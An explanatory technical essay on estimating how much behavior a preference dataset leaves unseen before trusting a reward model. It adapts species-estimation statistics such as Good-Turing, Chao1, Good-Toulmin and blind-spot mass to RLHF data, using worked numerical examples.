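# Estimating how much behavior a preference dataset leaves unseen before trusting a reward model

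## What preference data shows a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how good a judge would find the response. Developers of language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers train the reward model on a preference dataset, which records which of two or more responses to the same prompt a judge preferred.

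A language model can produce far more kinds of response than anyone could label, so a reward model ends up scoring behavior that resembles nothing in its training data. Those scores look like any others. Ecologists face a related problem when they want to know what a forest survey missed. In the 1940s the butterfly collector Alexander Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years of trapping in Malaya would bring, and statisticians have been refining the answer ever since. Their methods might also measure what a preference dataset leaves out. Whether that would help predict where a reward model fails depends first on what the data contain.

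### How developers collect the data

To collect preference data, developers sample two or more responses to each prompt from a policy, the model whose behavior they want to score and train. A judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better one. As Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), judges often answer on a five-point or eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually keep only which response the judge preferred and discard how strongly. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but those pairs contain only nine responses to one prompt, so the number of comparisons can make a dataset look much broader than it is.

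Lambert points out that a "chosen" response is only better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes every response in the comparison is wrong. It also matters which model wrote the responses, because different models write in different ways. Developers therefore prefer to collect comparisons on responses from the model they are training, or a close relative, but training then changes the model.

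Unlike preference data, demonstration data consists of recorded examples of an expert acting, which a learner imitates. For a language model, the examples are prompts with finished answers, written by people or, increasingly, by stronger models, and training raises the probability of each successive piece of the answer. Each demonstration shows one acceptable action and gives no information about the alternatives. Experts also avoid trouble, so the data has few examples of how to recover from it. For example, recordings of a careful driver include few skids, so a learner sees little of how to recover from one.

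### What the comparisons pin down

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

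The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For a comparison in which the judge chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

which is close to zero when the chosen response is far ahead and large when it is far behind. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average of this loss over the dataset.

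Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and a hundred judges compare only A with B. If 75 prefer A, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.75$, which means A scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, higher than B. The scores $(\ln 3, 0, -5)$ and $(\ln 3, 0, 5)$ for A, B and C both reach that minimum. C is by far the worst response under the first set of scores and by far the best under the second, but the loss is the same because the judges never compared C with anything.

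If a hundred judges also compare B with C and 75 prefer B, C's score is 1.10 below B's and therefore 2.20 below A's. The formula then predicts that 90% of judges would prefer A to C, even though nobody has compared the two. Comparisons can be chained in this way to predict preferences for unseen pairs, assuming that one score per response underlies the judges' choices.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if the judges' preferences have the Bradley-Terry form and the reward model is flexible enough to express them, minimizing the loss recovers the right preference probabilities for the pairs that occur in the data. The theorem gives no guarantee for other pairs. The scores also have no fixed zero point, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes no predicted preference. For this reason,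 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, which from random comparisons requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $N \log N$. They contrast this with the chatbot arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of rival language models, which had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A reward model instead computes the score from features of the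 text, and the comparisons determine how much each feature counts.

When no judge has compared C with anything, C's score depends on how the reward model generalizes from other comparisons. Suppose A has 200 words and cites two sources, B has 100 words and cites one, and C has 400 words and cites none. A reward model that adds 0.011 to the score per word fits the A–B comparisons perfectly, and so does one that adds 1.10 per source. The first predicts that 90% of judges would prefer C to A, while the second predicts that 90% would prefer A to C.

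In practice much of that generalization comes from the language model the reward model is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own pairs with identical data and settings. The gap between the two families narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With more data, roughly 100,000 comparisons, the difference between Gemma and Llama largely went away, though reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.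 These results show that part of a reward model's score comes from pretraining. They leave open how fast that part grows as responses get less like the training data, because the researchers tested one-word answers and did not measure how much those differ from the training comparisons.

### Responses as individuals, behavior types as species

Applying ecology's species statistics to preference data requires deciding what counts as a species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) offers a precedent from software testing. It applied these statistics to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find bugs. A week of fuzzing that finds no bugs does not show that the program has none, just as a survey that finds no new beetle species does not show that all of them have been found. The table compares the mapping from ecology to fuzzing with the one for preference data.

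| Ecology | Software testing, following Böhme | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One test input | One response |
| Species | The program behavior an input triggers, such as its path through the code | Behavior type: a class of responses that count as the same |
| Habitat | The program's input space | Target distribution: the behavior one wants to make a claim about, such as the deployed policy's |
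| Sampling effort | Inputs generated | Labels collected |

Every row fits preference data less closely than it fits beetles. Each comparison adds two responses to the same prompt, so the individuals aren't sampled independently. Biology determines a beetle's species, but someone has to decide whether polite refusals in English and French are one behavior type or two. And an ecologist normally samples the habitat she wants to know about, whereas a preference dataset contains responses from whatever policy existed when the data was collected.

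A single observation is also less informative in preference data than in a species survey. One beetle in a trap shows that its species lives in the forest, but one label on a response shows very little about the response's value, because the judge may have made a mistake and the label only describes the response relative to one alternative. A reward model needs enough comparisons of each type of response to learn from.

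### Three questions inside "how much is unseen"

"How much is unseen" can mean the *missing mass*, which is the probability that the next draw from the sampled distribution belongs to a type absent from the sample, or the *number of unseen types*. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes these as the classic questions of the field. For a reward model, there is also the *thinly seen share*, which is how much behavior belongs to types with too few labels to learn from.

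If all types were equally common, the missing mass would equal the proportion of types missing. With $K$ such types, the probability that a given type remains unseen after $n$ draws is about $e^{-n/K}$. A thousand labels drawn from a thousand equally common types would therefore miss about 37% of the types, which would hold about 37% of the probability. Real populations have a few common types and many rare ones, so the two figures differ.

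A recent forest survey illustrates all three quantities. *Floristic Diversity, Structure and Carbon Storage of a Sub-Andean Forest* (López-Vargas, Macías-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports 498 trees and shrubs of 35 species in five strips of a Colombian forest. Twelve species appeared exactly once (singletons) and four appeared twice (doubletons). These counts give an estimated missing mass of 2.4%, so roughly one in forty additional plants would belong to a new species. They also give an estimated total of 48.2 species, so the survey missed about 13, more than a quarter of the total. For the thinly seen share, a similar calculation from the doubletons assigns about 1.6% of the forest's plants to species that the survey found exactly once. Adding the missing mass gives 4% in species found at most once. The share would be larger if learning about a species took ten sightings.

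The first two figures can differ even more. In *From 153-year-old records to contemporary discoveries*, Goh, Jasrul and colleagues (2025) reported 50 species of land snail in 33 plots on Penang Hill in Malaysia. Counting by plots rather than by individual snails, they estimated that the sample covered 92.3% of occurrences, but extrapolated to 94 species, nearly twice the number found.

The missing mass matters more if a policy goes on behaving as it did when judges labeled its responses. In that case, a missing mass of 2% means that 2% of its responses fall outside the seen types, however many types that 2% contains. The number of unseen types matters more when something searches for them, as training against a reward model does. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, so a type that was one in a million beforehand can become common.

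These figures also apply only to the population that was sampled. The strips in Colombia lay in the forest interior, and the count included only trees and shrubs above a minimum thickness. López-Vargas and colleagues listed 281 species when they searched all 24 hectares and included herbs, mosses, lichens and the plants that grow on branches, but the 2.4% estimate does not cover that wider group.

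### The several meanings of "coverage"

Ecologists, software testers and learning theorists all talk about coverage, and a dataset can do very well on one definition and terribly on another.

*On species richness and rarefaction* defines coverage in ecology as the probability that the next individual belongs to a species already found. This is sample coverage, or one minus the missing mass, and it was 97.6% in the Colombian strips. Software testers usually mean code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests have executed. Böhme distinguishes sample coverage from species coverage, the share of all species found so far, and cites an estimate that biologists have described 14% of the Earth's 8.7 million species. Species coverage is therefore only 14%, but the next animal seen on a country walk is much more likely than that to belong to a known species.

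Learning theorists use a coverage coefficient to measure how much more weight a policy gives to some behavior than the training data does. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines a version for preference datasets. If 10% of a policy's responses are of a type that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio for that type is 100. A higher coefficient means worse coverage, the opposite of the ecologists' scale. Theorists need this measure because, as *Beyond RLHF* (2025) explains, the labeled responses come from one model while the guarantee concerns another. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the closely related concentrability coefficient, which is infinite when the best policy reaches situations that never appear in the data. In that case, no method can reliably improve the policy from the data alone. A dataset could have 99.9% sample coverage of its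 own source and still have an infinite coefficient for some other policy.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" in another sense, to mean the probability that a pretrained language model gives to high-quality responses. This is a property of the language model and doesn't involve labels.

### What someone about to trust a reward model needs to know

Suppose a company plans to train a policy against a reward model that agrees with the judges on 80% of comparisons held out from training. Those comparisons come from the same prompts, policy and judges as the training data, so they have the same gaps. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) distinguishes this kind of test from a test on a target domain with different prompts and response styles. The first measures whether the model learned the preferences in its source data, and the second whether what it learned is still useful in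 the target domain.

A company often has no labels from the target domain, because the policy it will deploy does not exist yet. It has a preference dataset and a count of how often each behavior type occurs in it. It needs to know how often the trained policy will produce types of responses that judges have rarely or never compared, and how wrong the reward model's scores will be on those responses.

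## What rare observations reveal about the unseen

In Malaya, Corbet caught 118 species of butterfly exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times. Fisher told him to expect about 75 new species from another two years of trapping. Alternately adding and subtracting Corbet's counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24, and so on up to the species caught fifteen times) gives the same figure. The rare species matter most because Corbet could easily have missed a species he caught only once. A long list of such species suggests that he missed many others like them.

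The same reasoning works for a preference dataset. Suppose one contains 10,000 responses, which a policy produced independently of each other, and someone has sorted them into 900 behavior types. (How to do the sorting is a problem of its own.) Write $f_k$ for the number of types that occur exactly $k$ times, so that $f_1$ is the number of singletons and $f_2$ the number of doubletons. These are the invented counts:

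| Times a type occurs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 300 | 120 | 70 | 45 | 30 | 335 |
| Responses in those types | 300 | 240 | 210 | 180 | 150 | 8,920 |

### The chance that the next response is new

The most direct way to measure the missing mass is to collect more responses and count how many belong to new types. At Bletchley Park during the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it without collecting more data, and Good published the method in 1953.

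Set one response aside and check whether its type occurs among the other 9,999. Then put it back and do the same with the next one. Because the responses are independent, each of them can stand in for a fresh draw. A response has no match among the others only if its type is a singleton, which is true of 300 responses out of 10,000. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore

$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{300}{10{,}000} = 3\%.$$

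Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, identifies this as leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard way of testing predictive models. Each check compares a response with only $n-1$ others, so the estimate is really of the missing mass after $n-1$ draws. To see how much that matters, let type $i$ have probability $p_i$. A sample of $n$ misses it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, which gives

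$$E[M_n] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n, \qquad E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The second sum is larger, but by no more than $1/n$, or 0.01 percentage points in the example.

In 2012 Anne Chao and Lou Jost published a correction for this difference. Each term of the first sum equals its counterpart in the second multiplied by $1-p_i$, so the correction needs a typical value of $p_i$ for a rare type. The singletons and doubletons supply one, $2f_2/((n-1)f_1+2f_2)$, and the estimated sample coverage becomes

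$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}\cdot\frac{(n-1)f_1}{(n-1)f_1+2f_2}.$$

In the example, the last fraction is 0.99992, so the correction lowers the estimated missing mass from 3% to 2.99976%. The correction is more useful in small surveys. With 20 animals, 10 singletons and 5 doubletons, it lowers the estimate from 50% to 47.5%.

Leave-one-out checks also estimate how much of the policy's behavior belongs to types that occur once in the dataset. When a response from a doubleton type is left out, exactly one match remains. The dataset contains 240 such responses, so the estimate is about 2.4%, while the types that occur once make up 3% of the dataset. Lee and Böhme (2025) note in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that raw frequencies overstate the probability of the types a sample contains, most of all for the rarest types.

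The types seen exactly $k$ times hold about $(k+1)f_{k+1}/n$ of the probability. Adding this up for $k$ from 0 to 4 gives 10.8%. If a reward model needed five examples of a type to score it sensibly, it would have too little data for 10.8% of the policy's responses, more than three times the missing mass.

The formula becomes erratic for common types. If three types occur 40 times each and no type occurs 41 times, it gives those three types a combined probability of zero. Practitioners usually switch to raw frequencies above a threshold that they have to choose. In *Besting Good–Turing*, Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) avoid the threshold by finding the distribution of type probabilities that makes all the counts together most likely, then using it to estimate each type's probability. They prove that Good-Turing is suboptimal for estimating a whole distribution, and their method beats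 it on English text and US census data. This supports using their method when the probability of every type matters, but $f_1/n$ is still a good choice for estimating the missing mass alone.

The leave-one-out check can work without types. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimator to data with a distance between any two points. A response counts as unmatched if no other response lies within a chosen distance of it, and the share of unmatched responses estimates the probability that the next response will lie farther than that from every response in the data.

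### How far off the estimate could be

The 3% comes from one random sample, and another sample from the same policy would give a different figure. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved limits on this kind of error that hold whatever the distribution of types. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a convenient form of the result. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

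$$\left|M - \frac{f_1}{n}\right| \le \frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) with 10,000 responses, the right-hand side is 5.1 percentage points, so we can conclude only that the missing mass is below about 8.1%. Reducing the 5.1-point margin to one point takes roughly 257,000 responses, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

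Most of the 5.1 points comes from two sources. Replacing one response changes $f_1$ by at most 2, so over 10,000 responses the estimate can stray about 3 points from its average. The true missing mass also varies from sample to sample because it depends on which types the sample contains, and this adds about 2.1 points. The number of singletons doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a dataset of 10,000 responses with no singletons would have the same 5.1-point margin.

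A guarantee that covers every possible distribution has to be pessimistic. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that Good-Turing's worst-case mean squared error is between $0.608/n$ and $0.617/n$. For 10,000 responses, that is a typical error of about 0.8 points. Chebyshev's inequality converts this mean squared error into a margin of 3.5 points at 95% confidence, which is tighter than 5.1. The paper also shows that no estimator can get its worst-case mean squared error below $1/(4n)$, a typical error of 0.5 points, which limits how much any estimator can improve on Good-Turing without assumptions about the distribution.

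The error for this particular dataset is probably smaller still. If the types' counts are roughly independent, the variance of the error is about $(f_1+2f_2)/n^2$. The $f_1$ term comes from chance variation in the number of singletons, and the $2f_2$ term comes from variation in which types go unseen. Here the standard error is 0.23 points, and a normal approximation gives a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 3.5%. I would use that interval as the working answer in a survey, but it is an approximation, and someone who needs a guarantee would have to use the 8.1% figure.

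Lee and Böhme wrote the expected missing mass as a long alternating series in $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$, with $f_1/n$ as its first term. Using the whole series removes almost all the bias but hardly changes the mean squared error, because little of that error comes from bias. They then used a search algorithm to find, among the many equivalent ways of writing the series, the one with the lowest estimated error on the sample at hand. In simulations with 100 types and 50 to 200 observations, the resulting estimators had roughly 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller. The advantage may not carry over to large datasets. On lines from Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking character as a type, the estimators cut the mean squared error by 29% with 100 lines but by only 2% with 500.

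These margins are all in percentage points, which help little when the missing mass is tiny. A company might need to know whether unseen behavior turns up once in a million responses or once in a hundred million. Suppose two policies behave identically except that one produces rare types with a total probability of $10^{-6}$ and the other $10^{-8}$. A sample of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of containing none of the first policy's rare types, and an even higher chance of containing none of the second's. The two datasets will usually look alike, even though one missing mass is a hundred times the other.

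With more data, this difficulty shifts to rarer behavior but does not go away. Elchanan Mossel and Mesrob Ohannessian proved that no estimator's *relative* error shrinks to zero for every distribution, even as the sample grows without limit. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports their result, concludes that any such guarantee needs assumptions about the distribution, and identifies conditions under which Good-Turing succeeds.

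### How many types are missing

The unseen types in the example hold about 3% of the probability, but that could be spread over ten types or ten thousand. The 300 singletons together hold an estimated 2.4%, or about 0.008% each. If the unseen types were just as common, there would be 3% ÷ 0.008% = 375 of them. Unseen types are probably rarer than singletons, in which case there are more than 375.

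Chao turned this reasoning into a lower bound in 1984. The expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are

$$E[f_0]=\sum_i(1-p_i)^n,\quad E[f_1]=\sum_i np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\quad E[f_2]=\sum_i\frac{n(n-1)}{2}p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}.$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that $\left(\sum a_ib_i\right)^2 \le \sum a_i^2 \sum b_i^2$ for any two lists of numbers. Take $a_i=(1-p_i)^{n/2}$ and $b_i=p_i(1-p_i)^{(n-2)/2}$. Their product is $p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, the same term as in $E[f_1]$ apart from the factor $n$, while the squares give the terms in $E[f_0]$ and $E[f_2]$. Substituting and rearranging,

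$$E[f_0]\;\ge\;\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{E[f_1]^2}{2\,E[f_2]}.$$

Chao1 replaces the expected counts with the observed ones. For the example, it gives $0.9999 \times 300^2/240$, or about 375 unseen types, and a total of at least 1,275. The two sides of the inequality are equal when every type has the same probability. Very common types add almost nothing to any of the three sums, so Chao1 is close to the true number when the *rare* types have similar probabilities, and underestimates it when some are much rarer than others.

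The inequality holds for expected values, so the estimate from a single sample can still exceed the true number. Chao1 also fails when there are no doubletons, because it divides by zero. Ecologists often use the variant $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$, which gives 371 here. The estimated total of 48.2 species for the Colombian forest comes from this variant.

No corresponding upper bound exists. If the example had a million more types, each with a probability of $10^{-12}$, their combined probability would be one in a million, and there would be a 99% chance that none of them appeared among 10,000 responses. In that case the counts, the 3% and the 375 would all stay the same, but the true number of unseen types would be over a million. Any number of types could go unseen this way if they were rare enough. An upper limit on richness therefore has to come from outside the data, for example from an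 assumption that no type is rarer than one in 100,000.

### How many new types more labels would find

A company deciding whether to pay for more labels faces Corbet's question of how many new types the extra labels would reveal. Good and George Toulmin published a general answer in 1956.

Let the new sample be $r$ times the size of the old one, so that $r=0.5$ for 5,000 more responses. A type with probability $p$ has an expected count of $\lambda = np$ in the old sample. The old sample misses it with probability of about $e^{-\lambda}$, and the new sample catches it with probability $1-e^{-r\lambda}$. Summing over types gives the expected number of discoveries:

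$$U=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\left(1-e^{-r\lambda_i}\right)=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\left(r\lambda_i-\frac{(r\lambda_i)^2}{2!}+\frac{(r\lambda_i)^3}{3!}-\cdots\right).$$

Now $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$ is the Poisson probability that a type occurs exactly $k$ times in the old sample. Added up over all types, it gives the expected value of $f_k$, which the data supply. The Good-Toulmin estimator is

$$\hat U = rf_1-r^2f_2+r^3f_3-r^4f_4+\cdots$$

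For the next 5,000 responses this is $150-30+8.75-2.8+0.9$, or about 127 new types. The first term, 150, is the number of new types expected if the current discovery rate of 3% held steady. The other terms allow for the rate falling as the new labels use up the easiest types to find. Setting $r=1$ gives the alternating sum that matches Fisher's answer to Corbet.

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, derives the first prediction interval for this estimator. The interval uses an estimated variance of $\hat U + r^2f_1 + r^4f_2 + r^6f_3 + \cdots$, which is about 211 in the example. This gives a standard error of 14.5 and a 95% interval of about 99 to 155 new types. The interval relies on a normal approximation that improves as the variance grows, so it suits a dataset that still yields many new types.

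Eriksson also proves that, for $r$ up to 1, Good-Toulmin's worst-case mean squared error is at most twice that of the best possible estimator. With 10,000 responses and $r=0.5$, Good-Toulmin's typical error in the worst case is 87 types, and no estimator can guarantee less than 71.

When $r$ is greater than 1, its powers grow instead of shrinking. For 20,000 more responses, where $r=2$, the running total in the example is 600, 120, 680, −40 and 920 after each of the first five terms. Later terms can swing the total much more. A single type that occurs 20 times in the data contributes $-2^{20}$, about minus one million, but with one more occurrence it would contribute about plus two million. The estimator is still right on average, but in any one sample the common types dominate the estimate, even though they have almost no bearing on what remains unseen.

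Stopping the series early helps, but the estimate then depends heavily on where it stops. Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu (2016) choose the stopping point at random and average over the choice, so that overshoots and undershoots largely cancel. This multiplies the $k$-th term by the probability that the series runs at least $k$ terms. If the number of terms is the number of heads in four coin tosses, the first four terms get weights of 15/16, 11/16, 5/16 and 1/16. The estimate for the next 20,000 responses is then a plausible 363 or so new types.

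Smoothing extends the range of reliable prediction, but Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu showed, as Eriksson recounts, that without further assumptions the ratio $r$ can be no more than some multiple of $\log n$. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so the limit in the example is on the order of 90,000 further responses, which a widely used language model can exceed in a day. Doubling the ratio would take a dataset of 100 million responses.

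Within this range, Eriksson computes the weights by numerical optimization instead of by coin tosses. The resulting estimator has a much smaller worst-case error than the smoothed series, and it did better on real datasets with many rare species. It brought little or no improvement where new discoveries were uncommon.

Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the types too rare to have shown up. A common one is a power law, under which the number of types with probability above $x$ grows like $x^{-\alpha}$ as $x$ gets smaller. Eriksson recommends estimating $\alpha$ by the proportion of seen types that are singletons, which is 300/900, or one third. The predicted number of new types is then $900\left((1+r)^{1/3}-1\right)$. For 5,000 more responses this gives 130, close to Good-Toulmin's 127. When the total reaches ten million responses, it gives 8,100.

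If the 375 types from Chao1 are instead all that exist, nearly all of them would appear well before ten million responses. The two assumptions give similar predictions for the next 5,000 responses, but their predictions for the next ten million differ by a factor of more than 20. The difference comes mainly from types too rare to appear in the first 10,000 responses, so those responses can't show which assumption is right. Eriksson derives error limits for the power-law prediction, but in tests they were so wide that they contained the true answer almost every time.

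### When one observation depends on the last

The derivations so far assume independent draws. Eriksson tested several estimators on messages from a social network, using the first part of the data to predict the rest. The new estimator predicted very well when the messages were shuffled into random order, but poorly when they were in their true order. People's conversations shift over time, so early messages are not a random sample of later ones. Eriksson suggests checking any dataset the same way, by predicting the second part from the first and comparing the prediction with the actual data.

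Dependence matters even more for an AI agent, whose behavior is a trajectory of actions. An agent editing a file will probably edit it again at the next step. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) studies such dependence using Markov chains, sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its example is a "sticky" chain that usually stays in its current state and otherwise jumps to a random one.

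Suppose there are a million equally likely states and the chain jumps with probability 0.01 at each step. In 10,000 steps it visits about 100 states, for about 100 steps each, and the missing mass is 99.99%. The Good-Turing estimate is the fraction of steps spent in states visited exactly once. That requires the chain to leave a state immediately after arriving, which happens at about one step in 10,000, so the estimate is around 0.01%. A longer trajectory doesn't necessarily help. Pananjady and colleagues prove that for any sequence length, with enough states and a jump probability of up to 1/4, the missing mass averages at least 75% while the Good-Turing estimate averages at most 25%.

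Their remedy, WingIt, extends the leave-one-out check. For each step, it also leaves out the steps just before and after, and looks for a match only among those further away. If this window is wide enough, the remaining steps are nearly independent of the one being tested. In the sticky chain, a state that the agent occupied for 100 steps in a row no longer counts as its own match, and the estimate correctly rises to nearly 100%. WingIt also did much better than Good-Turing in tests on sequences made from natural language text.

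Dependence still increases WingIt's mean squared error, which is roughly $T/n$. Here $T$ is the mixing time, the number of steps before the chain's state is nearly independent of where it started. For the sticky chain, $T$ is between 50 and 200 steps, so 10,000 steps give only about as much information as 50 to 200 independent observations. In general, no method can do much better. The user also has to choose the window, and a window that is too narrow brings back the original problem.

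*Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) extends the method to a broader class of sequences, including some in which a hidden state drives the observations. These are closer to the behavior of an agent whose plan doesn't show in its individual actions. The paper also estimates how much probability lies in types seen once, twice and so on, which gives the share of trajectory probability that lies in rarely seen types. Both results require the process to settle into a fixed long-run distribution, but a policy in training keeps changing. Choosing new samples based on earlier ones also introduces adaptive bias.

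Ordinary preference datasets have a milder version of the same problem, because several responses share a prompt. Suppose that for 80 of the 120 doubletons in the example, both occurrences are answers to the same prompt. Leaving out one *prompt* at a time would leave those 160 responses without a match too, raising the estimated missing mass from 3% to 4.6%. The higher figure is better for a claim about how the policy will respond to new prompts.

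### Asking about one part of the behavior

A company may care more about unseen behavior in one area than in others. If 40 of the 300 singletons are medical advice, unseen types of medical advice make up an estimated 40/10,000, or 0.4%, of the policy's responses. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, prove that this restricted estimate is about as reliable as the ordinary one, with a mean squared error that shrinks like $1/n$, as long as the company picks the area before looking at the data.

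For a reward model, the region of most interest is where its scores are wrong, and that region depends partly on the training data. Feldman and colleagues analyze a simpler case, a classifier that combines a general rule with a memory of every training example the rule gets wrong. Its training error is always zero, so it can't be used to predict the error on new data. The classifier gets a new example wrong only if the example is absent from the training data and the general rule gets it wrong, so its true error rate is the missing mass within the region where the rule fails. The natural estimate of that rate is the share of training examples that appear only once and that the general rule gets wrong.

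That estimate can be badly wrong if the choice of region depends too freely on the data. In the extreme case, the region contains exactly the types absent from the sample. It then contains no singletons, so the estimate is zero, while the true value is the entire missing mass. Feldman and colleagues show that a large error is possible even when the region's share of the sample accurately reflects its true share.

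The estimate is also provably accurate when the general rule comes from a sufficiently simple family. Simplicity here is measured by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. With $n$ examples, the mean squared error is at most of order $d\log(n/d)/n$, a bound that is small only when $d$ is much smaller than $n$. A reward model with billions of parameters is far too complex to meet that condition. A second guarantee depends on how much information the region carries about the particular sample. It could cover a large model whose errors barely depend on which examples it saw, but someone would have to show that this is true of the model in question. A fresh set of judged responses avoids the difficulty, because the share that falls in the region directly estimates the region's probability.

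## What counts as one behavior, and whose behavior is sampled

The 3% estimate for the 10,000 example responses depends on how they were sorted into 900 behavior types. Sorting the same responses differently can give any estimate from zero to 100%. The estimate also describes the behavior of the policy that wrote the responses, so even a good estimate can be irrelevant if we care about a different policy.

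### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use species statistics to ask how much of a machine learning system's working environment has too little training data. They divide the environment into states, which play the part of species. If state $x$ has probability $P(x)$ and occurs $N_n(x)$ times among $n$ examples, the blind-spot mass at threshold $\tau$ is

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}.$$

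The last factor equals 1 for a state with fewer than $\tau$ examples and 0 for any other, so the sum is the total probability of the poorly covered states. With $\tau = 1$, the sum is the missing mass. With $\tau = 5$, it also includes states that occur one to four times, so it is the thinly seen share with a cutoff of five.

A second version multiplies each term by a weight $w(x)$ for how much a mistake in that state would cost:

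$$B_n^*(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}.$$

Pal and colleagues illustrate it with data from wrist sensors and a threshold of 150 examples. Backward falls have a weight of 1 and make up 7.3% of the data. They add 0.073 to the total because their 122 examples fall below the threshold. Walking has 307 examples, so it adds nothing. The weights could help a company decide which labels to buy next. But nobody can weight an unseen type unless the weight depends on something known beforehand, such as the topic of the prompt.

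The blind-spot mass also splits a model's accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{Acc} = \big(1-B_n(\tau)\big)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{sup}} + B_n(\tau)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}},$$

where the two accuracies on the right are for well-covered and poorly covered states. Pal and colleagues call this a ceiling on accuracy. The equation holds for any model, because it only divides an average into two groups, and it becomes a ceiling only when someone supplies a value for $\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}$. Suppose the blind-spot mass is 95% and the model is right 90% of the time. The well-covered states can account for at most 5 of those 90 points, so the model must be right at least 89% of the time in the "blind" states. That can easily happen if it has learned from similar states. A large blind-spot mass therefore doesn't show that a model fails, and someone still has to measure its accuracy where data is thin.

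### Where the 95% comes from

One of the paper's datasets is PAMAP2, a public set of motion-sensor recordings. Pal and colleagues cut two people's recordings into 1,533 five-second windows. Defining a state as an activity, such as walking, gives 14 states. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor, in six bins, gives 44, and adding the intensity of movement, in three bins, gives 78. The blind-spot mass rises with each refinement because the same windows are spread over more states.

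The main result uses even finer states. The blind-spot mass at a threshold of five is 94.9% on a second set of sensor data with 1,674 windows. It is also 94.9% for 275 hospital admissions, where the state is the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. Pal and colleagues take the match as evidence that thin coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

Pal and colleagues present these figures as Good-Turing estimates. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, also describe the method as a direct application of Good-Turing. But Pal and colleagues write in their methods that they estimated each state's probability by its raw frequency, $N_n(x)/n$. The estimate for a state that never occurs is then zero, so unseen states add nothing to the total, and $B_n(1)$ is zero for every dataset. The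 94.9% is the share of the data in states that occur one to four times.

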